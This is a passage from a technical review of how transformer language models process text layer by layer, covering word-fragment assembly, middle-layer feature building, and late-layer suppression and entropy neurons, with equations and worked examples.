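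The position terms favour nearby tokens whatever the tokens are, and head 7's attention on real text closely followed the predicted pattern. The attention block in GPT-2's first layer already reads earlier tokens, which contradicts Lad and colleagues' description of the first layer as an extension of the embedding that depends only on the current token.

Kamoda and colleagues say they have explained only part of the process. A word with its own token doesn't need to be joined to the token before it, so something must switch the mechanism off in that case, and they have not found what does.

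### Activation patching with paired words

None of these experiments separates what attention contributes to a word from what the MLP blocks contribute. Busigin and Pinter separated the two with activation patching, which combines two runs of a model. The researcher runs the model on a source input and saves one component's output at one position. The researcher then runs the model on a target input, replacing the same component's output at that position with the saved one, and the later layers run as usual. If the result moves towards the source run's result, the saved output carried information that made the two runs differ.

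Their measure of success, canonicity, compares a split word with the same word as a single token. It is the cosine similarity between the two vectors at the second-to-last layer:

$$c = \frac{h_{\text{split}} \cdot h_{\text{whole}}}{\lVert h_{\text{split}} \rVert \, \lVert h_{\text{whole}} \rVert}$$

Here $h_{\text{split}}$ comes from the last fragment. Canonicity also tracks the model's predictions. In the highest-scoring fifth of splits, the model's top next-token prediction matched its top prediction after the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest-scoring fifth.

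Each experiment pairs a split that works with one that fails. In the first type of pair, both splits end with the same fragment, as in "po|or" (canonicity 0.91) and "err|or" (0.48). Both runs have the same embedding at "or", so any difference there must come through attention from the first fragment. In the second type, both splits start with the same fragment, as in "fo|lder" (0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51). Attention can bring forward nearly the same information in both runs, so they differ mainly in what the last fragment adds. For Llama-2-7B there were more than 6,000 pairs of each type.

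After patching from "po|or" into "err|or", they measured how similar the result was to the whole word "poor". The share of the gap closed is

$$\frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

where all three values are similarities to the source's whole word. When the first fragment differed, patching the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from 0) raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69. Successful splits reached 0.91, so the patch closed 0.25 of 0.47, or 53%. No other component in any layer closed as much.

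When the two runs shared the first fragment, the same patch closed only 1% of the gap. Attention's output was already nearly identical in the two runs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, so there was little to transfer. The result therefore doesn't show that attention is unnecessary for "folder". Patching the layer-1 MLP closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention brings a signal from the first fragment, and the MLP combines it with the last fragment.

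The attention result has good controls. Patching closed 50.8% of the gap for split words but only 6.2%, on a comparable measure, for ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". It also raised the share of top next-token predictions that matched those after the source's whole word from 3.5% to 27.6%, whereas a patch from an unrelated word raised it only to 3.9%. Three heads in layer 1 together accounted for 39% of the gap.

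The MLP result is harder to interpret because the MLP receives the last fragment's own embedding, so its output for "fo|lder" might carry information about "lder" as well as "folder". Outputs from unrelated words closed only 12% of the gap, but another word ending in "lder" would be a better control. The layer 0 MLP also matters. Setting the layer 1 MLP's output to zero at the last fragment lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, and doing the same in layer 0 had a similar effect.

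Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLP blocks as retrieving words from an inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter reject this description because canonicity changed smoothly when they scaled the MLP's output up or down. But they scaled the output after the MLP had produced it. A vector retrieved from a table would probably give an equally smooth curve, so the experiment does not settle the dispute.

### Longer words and other models

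The same division of labour appeared in all twelve models they tested, but the number of layers it took varied. Each cell below shows the first layer, counting from 0, at which patching the whole residual stream at the last fragment closed at least 80% of the gap.

| Position encoding | Models | Two fragments | Three fragments | Four fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
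| ALiBi | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned | 5 | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

Rotary encoding turns each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so a head's score can depend directly on the distance between tokens. ALiBi lowers the score in proportion to distance. Learned encoding, as in GPT-2, gives each position its own vector, and the model has to compute distances from those vectors. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with direct access to distance can pick out the previous fragment in one step.

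They haven't tested this explanation, but grouping the models by size, training data or tokenizer doesn't produce the same split. For example, GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a tokenizer and a training set, but GPT-J, which uses rotary encoding, reaches the threshold at layer 1, while GPT-Neo, which uses learned positions, reaches it at layer 5. The larger GPT-2 models don't reach it until layer 7, so a first-layer head like the one Kamoda and colleagues found probably only starts the process.

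Position encoding also affects how early detokenization happens relative to the model's depth. For words split into four fragments, the stage lasts past the middle of BLOOM, which has 30 layers and uses ALiBi. A fixed boundary after the first few layers would be wrong for these words.

In Llama-2-7B, detokenization takes three more layers for three-fragment words than for two-fragment words, but only one more for six-fragment words than for three-fragment words. Intermediate fragments help by passing information along. In "part|ic|ipa|tion", "ic" and "ipa" can carry information about "part" to "tion". Replacing the vectors at all intermediate positions with those from a failed split lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-fragment words and 21% in five-fragment words. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) similarly describes models building larger fragments before the full word.

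The outcome can often be predicted before the later layers run. At layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, Busigin and Pinter used the difference between the average vectors of the most and least successful fifths of splits as a linear probe. It separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in sentences, though leaving out the middle three fifths made the task easier. Across the twelve models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for words on their own and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

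### How strong the evidence is

Detokenization is the best-supported of the four stages because the hypothesis describes a specific operation, and researchers have intervened on it directly. Patching can make a model treat "err|or" more like "poor", a causal effect that probe scores could not establish. Different methods also support the same basic sequence, in which attention collects the fragments and MLP blocks help form the word. Kaplan and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B, attention from the last fragment to the first was strongest in the first few layers and then fell by up to 90%.

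Each component still has only a partial effect. Attention in layer 1 leaves 47% of the gap open, and the 53% for the MLP comes from a different set of pairs, so the two figures can't be added to give a complete explanation. Canonicity also requires a single-token version of the word as a reference. Rare words and names, for which detokenization matters most, don't have one. The repetition test covers them, but it failed on more than a fifth of words and doesn't show why.

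Models may not all combine fragments in the same way. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) sorts six models into three groups by how they build a word's vector, although in most of them the result is close to the sum of the fragments' vectors.

Nearly all of this evidence is in English. The vocabulary experiment worked well in Arabic, where Llama-2-7B predicted the added words correctly about 40% of the time. But *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) finds that tolerance for unusual splits varies widely between languages, and that stronger models are not necessarily more tolerant. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made early layers better at assembling words in Arabic and German but worse in Chinese.

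## Feature building and the turn toward prediction

After a decoder joins the fragments of a word, it still has to determine the word's meaning in context and predict what comes next. Lad and colleagues propose that it does this largely in two steps. In their account, the middle layers build features, such as the sense of a word, which a probe can read well before the output distribution narrows. Their main evidence is a comparison of two curves.

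### Word sense and output entropy

The task in the Word-in-Context (WiC) test is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to do this using the shared word's vectors at each layer. In all the model families, accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then declined. Even at its peak, accuracy was only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

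The low accuracy may be partly due to the test. In "the bank of the river", a decoder's vector at "bank" can't reflect the word "river", which comes later. A probe on the last token of each sentence might be more accurate, and its accuracy might also peak at a different layer.

The other curve shows the entropy of next-token predictions from the logit lens, which decodes each layer's output as if it came from the last layer. Entropy stayed high until about halfway through the network and then fell steadily. The KL divergence between these predictions and the model's final output also began to fall around the middle. Lad and colleagues infer that the middle layers contain meaningful features but have not yet turned them into a confident prediction.

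This comparison is uneven because the trained word-sense probe can adapt to each layer's format, unlike the logit lens. Features could therefore seem to develop before predictions even if the two developed together.

### How much of the delay comes from the lens

GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, so the entropy of its predictions can't exceed 15.6 bits. A model that ignored the context would have lower entropy than that if it gave each token a probability equal to its frequency in ordinary text. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues counted tokens in English Wikipedia for *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* and found that the ten most frequent make up about a quarter of the text. The next 90 account for 16% to 20%, the next 900 for 16% to 21%, and the rest for 35% to 40%. With these shares, the entropy is at most about 12 bits. Ignoring the context therefore can't explain an entropy well above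 12 bits, and Lad and colleagues' charts for GPT-2 extend to 16.

Gupta and colleagues also compared the logit lens with the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer. In the early layers, the logit lens mostly ranked rare tokens first and greatly underestimated the probability of common ones. The tuned lens gave tokens about the same average probabilities as the final layer did.

The flat first half of the entropy curve is probably in part an artefact of the logit lens, as Lombardo and colleagues' comparison of lenses also suggested. The later decline is more likely to be real, because predictions from a trained lens also approach the final output with depth, but the logit lens does not reliably show where the decline begins.

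### How MLP outputs raise token scores

Each active MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, which could be how features become predictions. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) treats the neuron's input weights as a key and this vector, $v_i$, as the value stored with it in a memory. It conjectures that each key detects a pattern in the input and each value represents which tokens tend to follow that pattern. For example, a neuron that detects "lost her keys in" might raise the scores of place names.

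Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, treated the residual stream as a distribution over the vocabulary that each MLP block updates. Ignoring normalization and later layers, an active neuron changes the logits by

$$\Delta u = m_i \, W_U v_i$$

where $m_i$ is the neuron's activation and $W_U$ is the output matrix. Because softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit, adding to a token's score multiplies its odds. In the earlier example, "Toronto", "Paris" and "the" had logits of 2, 1 and 0 and probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a neuron adds 1 to the score of "Toronto", its odds rise by a factor of about 2.7 and the probabilities become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

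Geva and colleagues found that the tokens a single value vector promotes often form a recognizable concept. They used these vectors to reduce the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost half, which is some evidence that the vectors affect the output as their projections onto the vocabulary suggest. Their simple rule for stopping early saved 20% of the computation on average, so some predictions are ready well before the last layer. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds value vectors almost as easy to interpret as the features of a sparse autoencoder, which is a separately trained network.

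### Prediction neurons by depth

A neuron's effect on the vocabulary can also be used to classify it. If $w_{\text{out}}$ is the vector a neuron writes to the stream, $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ contains one number $x_t$ for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. With mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the skew and kurtosis of these numbers are

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{x_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{x_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

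Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have values far from the rest, and the sign of the skew shows whether those values are mostly above or below the mean. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Here are three invented neurons in a model with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens:

| Effect on scores | Skew | Kurtosis | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises 10 tokens by 1 | 9.8 | 98 | Prediction |
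| Lowers 10 tokens by 1 | −9.8 | 98 | Suppression |
| Raises half by 1, lowers half by 1 | 0 | 1 | Partition |

The classification comes from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), which gives an example of each type from GPT-2 medium. One neuron raises the scores of years, another lowers the scores of tokens containing an open parenthesis, and a third separates tokens that begin with a space from those that don't. Nearly all the "universal" neurons found in the later layers, meaning those that behave similarly in separately trained models, belonged to one of these types.

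Lad and colleagues applied an automated version of the classification to their 16 models. Prediction neurons began to appear around the midpoint and became more common until about 85% of the way through the network (layer 27 in a 32-layer model). Their share fell over roughly the last 10% of the layers, where suppression neurons outnumbered them.

The logit lens's predictions approached the final output fastest in the layers where prediction neurons were becoming more common. The strongest Phi models had nearly 15% prediction neurons and 25% suppression neurons per layer, several times the density in GPT-2 or Pythia. Phi-1 had fewer prediction neurons than the later Phi models, and its predictions approached the final output more gradually. This fits the idea that these neurons form the prediction, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish it.

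The logit lens and the neuron projection aren't independent measurements, because both use the output matrix. A difference in format that makes the logit lens inaccurate at a middle layer will also cause the projection to misclassify neurons there. A middle-layer neuron could also raise a token's score indirectly, by activating a later neuron, and its own projection would not show this. The classification therefore identifies neurons that directly affect the scores of particular tokens, and the method may partly explain their absence from the first half of the layers.

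The classification also doesn't show that a model relies on these neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that setting the outputs of universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions, while doing the same to all the other neurons had little effect. But universal neurons in the early layers were especially important, so this result isn't specific to the late neurons that raise token scores directly.

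### Predicting "-ing"

Lad and colleagues call the third stage prediction ensembling because they think many neurons contribute weak evidence for the same token. To test this in GPT-2 XL, they chose 32 prediction and suppression neurons with a strong effect on "-ing" tokens. They trained linear probes to predict, from the neurons' activations just before a token, whether that token would end in "-ing", first using one neuron at a time and then groups. Each example gave the model a 24-token context, and in half of the examples the next token ended in "-ing".

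The best single neurons were suppression neurons, whose probes did about as well as the model. Groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron and sometimes better than the model.

The improvement is evidence that the neurons carry complementary information, but it would be expected from almost any set of noisy signals. For example, if three independent signals are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. The comparison with the model is also uneven, because the probes were trained on a two-way choice while the model was trained to choose among all the tokens in its vocabulary. MLP outputs add up in the residual stream, so the model has a way of combining the neurons. Removing several neurons together and measuring the effect on "-ing" predictions would test whether the model depends on the combination.

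### Common words before rare ones

Gupta and colleagues found results that are hard to reconcile with a single turn toward prediction halfway through the network. They applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models continued passages from Wikipedia. After the first layer of Pythia, the top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third at the last layer. About 80% of these early predictions later changed. When the first layer's top prediction was a rarer token, it almost always changed.

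Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". They argue that a common token is the best guess when little information about the context is available. But the lens would also minimize its training loss by predicting common tokens from so little information, whatever the model is doing. To check for this bias, they retrained the lens after cutting the contribution of "the" to its loss by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers, so the lens's training probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

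They also recorded the first layer at which the model's eventual choice became the lens's top prediction. These are approximate averages for Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers:

| Token the model eventually chose | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 | 0.16 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | 20 | 0.63 |
| One-token answer to a factual question | 15 | 0.47 |
| Three-token answer: first token | 27 | 0.84 |
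| Three-token answer: second token | 20 | 0.63 |
| Three-token answer: third token | 12 | 0.38 |

The early result for determiners is partly an artifact of the lens. If the lens predicts "the" for most early vectors, it will be right early whenever the answer is "the". However, function words also came first when the researchers measured the layer after which the top prediction stopped changing. The pattern in the answers has a simpler explanation, because "City" is easy to predict after "New York".

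The type of task matters as well. In multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens ranked the valid options, such as A, B, C and D, near the top in the first half of the network, and their order changed in later layers. Gupta and colleagues tested this without a lens by copying the vector at the answer position from a sentiment question into a run on a multiple-choice question. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but from a later layer onwards it answered "positive" or "negative".

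This is good evidence that the network has determined the type of answer by its middle layers, at least for these prompts, but weaker evidence of two separate operations. After an early patch, the remaining attention blocks can still attend to the multiple-choice question and replace what was copied. Fewer blocks remain to do this after a late patch.

These results support the earlier objection that a single boundary for all tokens may be an artefact of averaging. A determiner can be the top-ranked prediction at layer 5, when some models are still joining fragments, while the first token of a long answer may not reach that rank until prediction neurons are near their peak. In multiple-choice questions, the model also narrows the set of possible answers before choosing one, so prediction partly overlaps with the proposed feature-building stage.

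### Middle layers without the output vocabulary

Layers can also be compared without the output matrix. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, used each layer's vectors as summaries of texts in 32 classification, clustering and ranking tasks. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer did better than the last. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Useful information about a text is therefore easier to extract before a decoder's last layers prepare its output. The advantage also appeared in BERT, which doesn't predict the next token, so next-token prediction can't be the only cause.

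Skean and colleagues also measured how widely the token vectors within a text are spread. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of dot products between all the vectors, the measure is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

This entropy is calculated over directions, whereas the logit-lens experiment used the entropy of predictions. It is low when a few directions account for most of the vectors' squared length. In Pythia 410M it dropped sharply in the middle layers, while in BERT it stayed high. Skean and colleagues suggest that decoders filter out unneeded detail in their middle layers, which would be a plausible sign of feature building.

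However, a single token can cause the drop. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the first token's vector becomes extremely long in the middle layers of many decoders. Suppose one vector has length 1,000 and 100 others have length 1. The long vector then accounts for at least 99.99% of the total squared length, and the entropy can't exceed about 0.002 bits, however varied the other vectors are. In Llama 3 8B, the entropy fell to 0.02 bits, but stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits when the first MLP block was prevented from enlarging this vector.

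The drop therefore provides little information about features of the other words. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) reports no clear drop in models with gated attention, which can scale down what attention adds, so the drop isn't a necessary stage of language processing. Skean and colleagues' results on the 32 tasks are better evidence for feature building because they measure what the vectors are useful for.

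Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose three phases: mixing information between tokens in the first 20% of the layers, compression until about 85%, and refinement after that. These proportions are close to those of Lombardo and colleagues, and neither scheme has a boundary at the midpoint.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, measured a different property of the vectors, their intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent features needed to describe small differences between them. In $d$ dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance $r$ grows like $r^d$, so doubling the number of neighbours requires multiplying the distance by $2^{1/d}$. This factor is 2 in one dimension but only 1.07 in ten, and they estimated $d$ from such ratios.

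The measurements used the last token of thousands of 20-word sequences in five decoders, each with 32 layers. In four of them, a phase of high dimension began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. Untrained models had no such peak, and the dimension stayed low on shuffled text, so the peak depends on both training and coherent input.

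This doesn't contradict the drop Skean and colleagues found in similar layers, because they compared tokens within one text and included the very large first vector, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of different texts.

Cheng and colleagues then trained probes on several of the sentence tests that Jawahar and colleagues had used on BERT. Information about sentence length declined around the start of the high-dimensional phase. Accuracy at detecting disturbed word order, replaced words and swapped clauses generally peaked during this phase, as did accuracy at classifying sentiment and toxicity. In OPT, these changes and the peak in dimension all came later. Because they shifted together, this is better evidence of a link than if they had occurred at the same relative depth in every model, although the researchers didn't change the dimension to see whether accuracy changed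 with it.

After the phase, accuracy mostly stayed level. The word-sense probe's accuracy instead declined in later layers, possibly because it was applied to a word in the middle of a sentence, while Cheng and colleagues probed the last token. Some features remain after prediction begins, so "feature building" at best describes when features become available, not how long they last.

### One operation or several

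The evidence suggests that much information about meaning is generally readable by the middle layers, while predictions of content words mostly form later. It doesn't show that the middle layers all perform the same operation. Resolving the sense of "bank", recalling a city and collecting the valid options in a quiz may require quite different computations, and any of them could raise a probe's score even if the logit lens shows little progress toward the final prediction.

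"Feature building" is therefore best treated as a label for the work between joining fragments and raising the scores of particular tokens. The earlier swapping experiment suggests that some of this work is refinement shared across blocks, but it doesn't show what they refine. A test comparable to Busigin and Pinter's patching of word fragments would transfer one sense of "bank" from one sentence to another, trace which components supply it, and check whether the model's next words change to match.

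## Suppression, confidence and sharpening in the last layers

A decoder's last layers still change its prediction after it has formed. Lad and colleagues call this final stage residual sharpening and describe it as the removal of obsolete features that add noise. The name covers three effects. A layer can lower the scores of particular tokens, change the model's confidence without changing the ranking of the tokens, or narrow the output distribution. An invented vocabulary of "Toronto", "Paris" and "the", with logits of 4, 2 and 0, illustrates the differences. Entropy is measured in nats, which use the natural logarithm (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

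| Change | New logits | Top token | Its probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2, 0 | Toronto | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| "Paris" lowered by 2 | 4, 0, 0 | Toronto | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| "Toronto" lowered by 3 | 1, 2, 0 | Paris | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| All multiplied by 0.71 | 2.83, 1.41, 0 | Toronto | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| All multiplied by 1.5 | 6, 3, 0 | Toronto | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Lowering a token's logit sharpens the output distribution if another token is the most likely, but can flatten it if the lowered token is the most likely. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number keeps their order, but can sharpen or flatten the distribution. Evidence that the last layers suppress tokens or control confidence is therefore not enough to show that they sharpen the output.

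### Suppression neurons

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reported the late shift from prediction neurons to suppression neurons before Lad and colleagues found it in their 16 models. The earlier study used five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random starting weights. In all five, prediction neurons became more common from about the midpoint of the network until the very end, where the number of suppression neurons rose sharply. This close agreement makes it unlikely that the pattern is an accident of one training run. The pattern also appeared in five Pythia models, so it doesn't depend on GPT-2's use of the same matrix for input embeddings and output scores.

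The study was mainly a search for universal neurons. It correlated the activations of each neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other four, over 100 million tokens, and kept the highest correlation from each model. A neuron counted as universal if these correlations averaged at least 0.5 above a baseline from randomly mixed neurons. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (1.3%) passed, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 small. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, a later study of five GPT-2 models, reports that such neurons appear early in training and that more than 80% stay universal from one checkpoint to later ones.

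Some kinds of universal neuron are concentrated at particular depths. In GPT-2 medium, neurons that respond to a single word or word fragment were mostly in the first two layers, and neurons that respond to the previous token were most common in layers 4 to 6. Neurons that respond to grammatical features, such as plurals and verb forms, were not concentrated in any part of the network. These results give some support to a division between early and late processing in decoders, but none to a separate grammar stage.

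The role of the late suppression neurons in prediction is less clear. They fired far more often when the next token was one they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the scores of years was more active before a year such as "1970". *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* suggests that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, as part of an ensemble like the one Lad and colleagues propose.

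If this is right, suppression neurons often lower the scores of good candidates, not just leftover noise. When the suppressed token is the model's top prediction, the output usually becomes less certain, as in the third row of the table. Lad and colleagues note that suppression neurons become common while entropy is generally falling, but other components in the same layers could be causing the fall. One could test whether suppression neurons contribute by removing the active ones at each position and recording whether entropy rises or falls. Counting neurons can't show this, because a count includes neurons that rarely fire.

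### A head that suppresses copying

Attention heads can suppress tokens too. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains most of what one head does in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict "love" again because it is already in the text. The head attends back to "love" and lowers that token's score, which leaves more probability for "war". It also lowers "Adobe" after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", where a copying model would predict "Adobe" again but the actual next word is "passwords".

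McDougall and colleagues first checked this description against the head's weights. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated which scores the head would lower if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own score was among the ten lowered most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the model were predicting a given token. For 95.7% of tokens, it would attend most strongly to an earlier copy of that token.

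They then tested the head on web text by deleting everything it does except copy suppression. They kept its response only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part of that response that lowered the same token's score. They replaced the rest with its average over many texts. If $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the resulting KL divergence from the intact model, and $D_{\text{none}}$ is the divergence when the head's whole direct contribution is replaced by its average, the share explained is

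$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{none}}} = 76.9\%$$

This is unusually strong evidence for a claim about one component, because it covers ordinary text, not just a few chosen prompts. It doesn't explain when the head suppresses a copy strongly and when weakly.

Most other heads lowered the entropy of the model's output, but this head raised it and made the model less overconfident. A component can therefore both remove a bad prediction and widen the distribution. McDougall and colleagues don't know whether the head forms in training because it limits overconfidence or because it corrects crude copying. In the second case, its effect on confidence would be incidental. They found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models.

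The head also complicates experiments that remove parts of a model. When the researchers disabled three heads that copy a name to the output, this head and a similar one had less to suppress, so the name lost less of its score than expected. These two heads accounted for 39% of the amount by which later heads compensated for the loss.

### Changing confidence through normalization

Some neurons in the last layer have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the ranking of tokens. This is surprising because only normalization and the output matrix come after the last layer. Training also usually penalizes large weights, so the weights of a neuron with no effect should shrink.

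The explanation is in the final normalization. Let $h$ be the final vector after subtracting the mean of its entries, and $d$ the number of entries. The standard deviation is then $\lVert h \rVert / \sqrt{d}$, and the logits are

$$u = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{W_U h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

with the learned scale included in the output matrix $W_U$ and the learned offset left out. Suppose a neuron adds a vector $v$ that is perpendicular to $h$ and that the output matrix nearly ignores, so that $W_U v \approx 0$. The top of the fraction hardly changes, but the bottom grows:

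$$u' \approx u\,\frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert h \rVert^2 + \lVert v \rVert^2}}$$

If $h$ and $v$ both have length 10, the new length is $\sqrt{200}$, or about 14.1, and every logit shrinks to 0.71 times its old value. The logits 4, 2 and 0 become 2.83, 1.41 and 0. "Toronto" is still first, but its probability falls from 0.87 to 0.77 and the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.66 nats. The fourth row of the table shows this case.

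*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* named these entropy neurons. Raising the activation of one in GPT-2 medium greatly increased the standard deviation that the final normalization divides by. This raised the entropy of the next-token distribution but left the rank of the correct token mostly the same. Another neuron, one layer earlier, wrote in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.89) and lowered the entropy.

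The opposite effect is possible because $h$ may already have a component along the ignored direction $v$. If $h$ has length 10 and its component along $v$ has length 6, removing that component leaves a vector of length 8. Every logit then grows by a factor of 1.25, and the probability of "Toronto" rises from 0.87 to 0.92. The same neuron can therefore raise or lower confidence, depending on what is already in the stream. This might explain why increasing an entropy neuron's activation sometimes lowered entropy in the study.

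The mechanism also makes one of Lad and colleagues' signatures of the last two stages harder to interpret. In all 16 of their models, the MLP blocks' outputs had larger norms towards the final layers. A larger output could contain stronger evidence for particular tokens, but it makes the model less confident if most of it lies in directions that the output matrix ignores.

### Ablations with the divisor held fixed

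Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, first checked that such directions exist. The output matrix of GPT-2 small turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. When its 768 perpendicular input directions are ordered from strongest to weakest effect, roughly the last dozen have almost no effect on the logits, although the matrix is large enough for every direction to have a visible one. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively in these weakest directions.

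They next replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, $-\log p$ for the correct next token. They did this twice, once letting the normalization's divisor change as usual and once holding it at its original value. The first measurement gives the total effect, TE, and the second the direct effect, DE. The share of the effect that goes through normalization is roughly

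$$1 - \frac{\text{DE}}{\text{TE}}$$

For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the direct and total effects did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect. This is better evidence for the proposed route than an unusual pattern in the weights, because measuring the direct effect blocks only that route.

The share was about 80% for entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that dropout, which randomly sets values to zero during training, may encourage the mechanism. They compared two otherwise identical Pythia models and found that the weakest directions of the output matrix had less effect in the one trained with dropout. They didn't test whether this difference led to stronger entropy neurons.

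Models are trained to minimize loss, so lowering confidence can help if it prevents a few very large losses, even when it slightly raises the loss on many correct predictions. In the worked example, the loss when "Toronto" is correct rises from 0.14 to 0.26 nats, but the loss when "the" is correct falls from 4.14 to 3.09. The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 small had this effect. For instance, after "Mes" the model confidently and wrongly predicted "otherapy", and the neuron reduced the loss.

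Stolfo and colleagues fed GPT-2 small a passage of 100 tokens twice in a row. The model was much more confident the second time because its induction heads could copy from the first pass. Limiting the strongest entropy neuron to its average activation from the first pass lowered the entropy by up to a further 70%. In natural text with a repeated sequence of six tokens, the reduction was at most 20%.

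The neuron seems to respond to repetition itself more than to any particular word. When the researchers made the most important induction head attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average during repetition, the activation fell only to about 8. The averaged output no longer identified the next word, but it could still indicate that the text was repeating. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines whether entropy neurons help regulate copying from the context.

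### Models without normalization

If entropy neurons work through normalization, they should stop working in a model without it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed normalization from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the changing divisor in each normalization step with a constant, one step at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement. On web text, the modified GPT-2 medium had a next-token loss only 0.025 nats higher than a control model that kept its normalization and had the same amount of extra training.

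Replacing the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons with their averages raised the loss in the original GPT-2 medium but had no effect in the model without normalization. The derivation predicts this, since a constant divisor does not change when the vector gets longer. The experiment also shows that these neurons had not gained another way of affecting the output. Their effect was also smaller in the control model, which means that the extra training alone weakened them.

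The average entropy of the output fell from 2.86 in the original model to 2.53 in the model without normalization. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, also got worse. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it gives its top choice a probability of 0.8. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. One would expect this from disabling neurons that limit confidence, but Baroni and colleagues consider the change too large for these neurons to be the only cause. Other parts of the network had also adapted to normalized inputs.

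These models also give reason for caution about counts of prediction and suppression neurons, because the projection used to make the counts ignores any change in the divisor. When Baroni and colleagues used a similar shortcut to estimate the effects of attention heads in the original GPT-2 small, the average error was about half the size of the average effect. They didn't measure the error for neurons, but it can be large for an entropy neuron, because the shortcut predicts that the neuron has almost no effect on the output.

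### Token-frequency neurons

A model can also become less confident by moving its output towards a default prediction, in which each token's probability is its frequency in ordinary text. In Pythia 410M, Stolfo and colleagues found that outputs with higher entropy were closer to this default prediction. They also found neurons in the last layer that adjust how close the output is to it.

These token-frequency neurons change each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency $f_t$:

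$$u'_t = u_t + \alpha \log f_t$$

The softmax turns this addition into a multiplication by $f_t^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, if a token is 100 times as common as another, its probability relative to the other's increases tenfold. Unlike an entropy neuron, a token-frequency neuron can therefore change the ranking of tokens.

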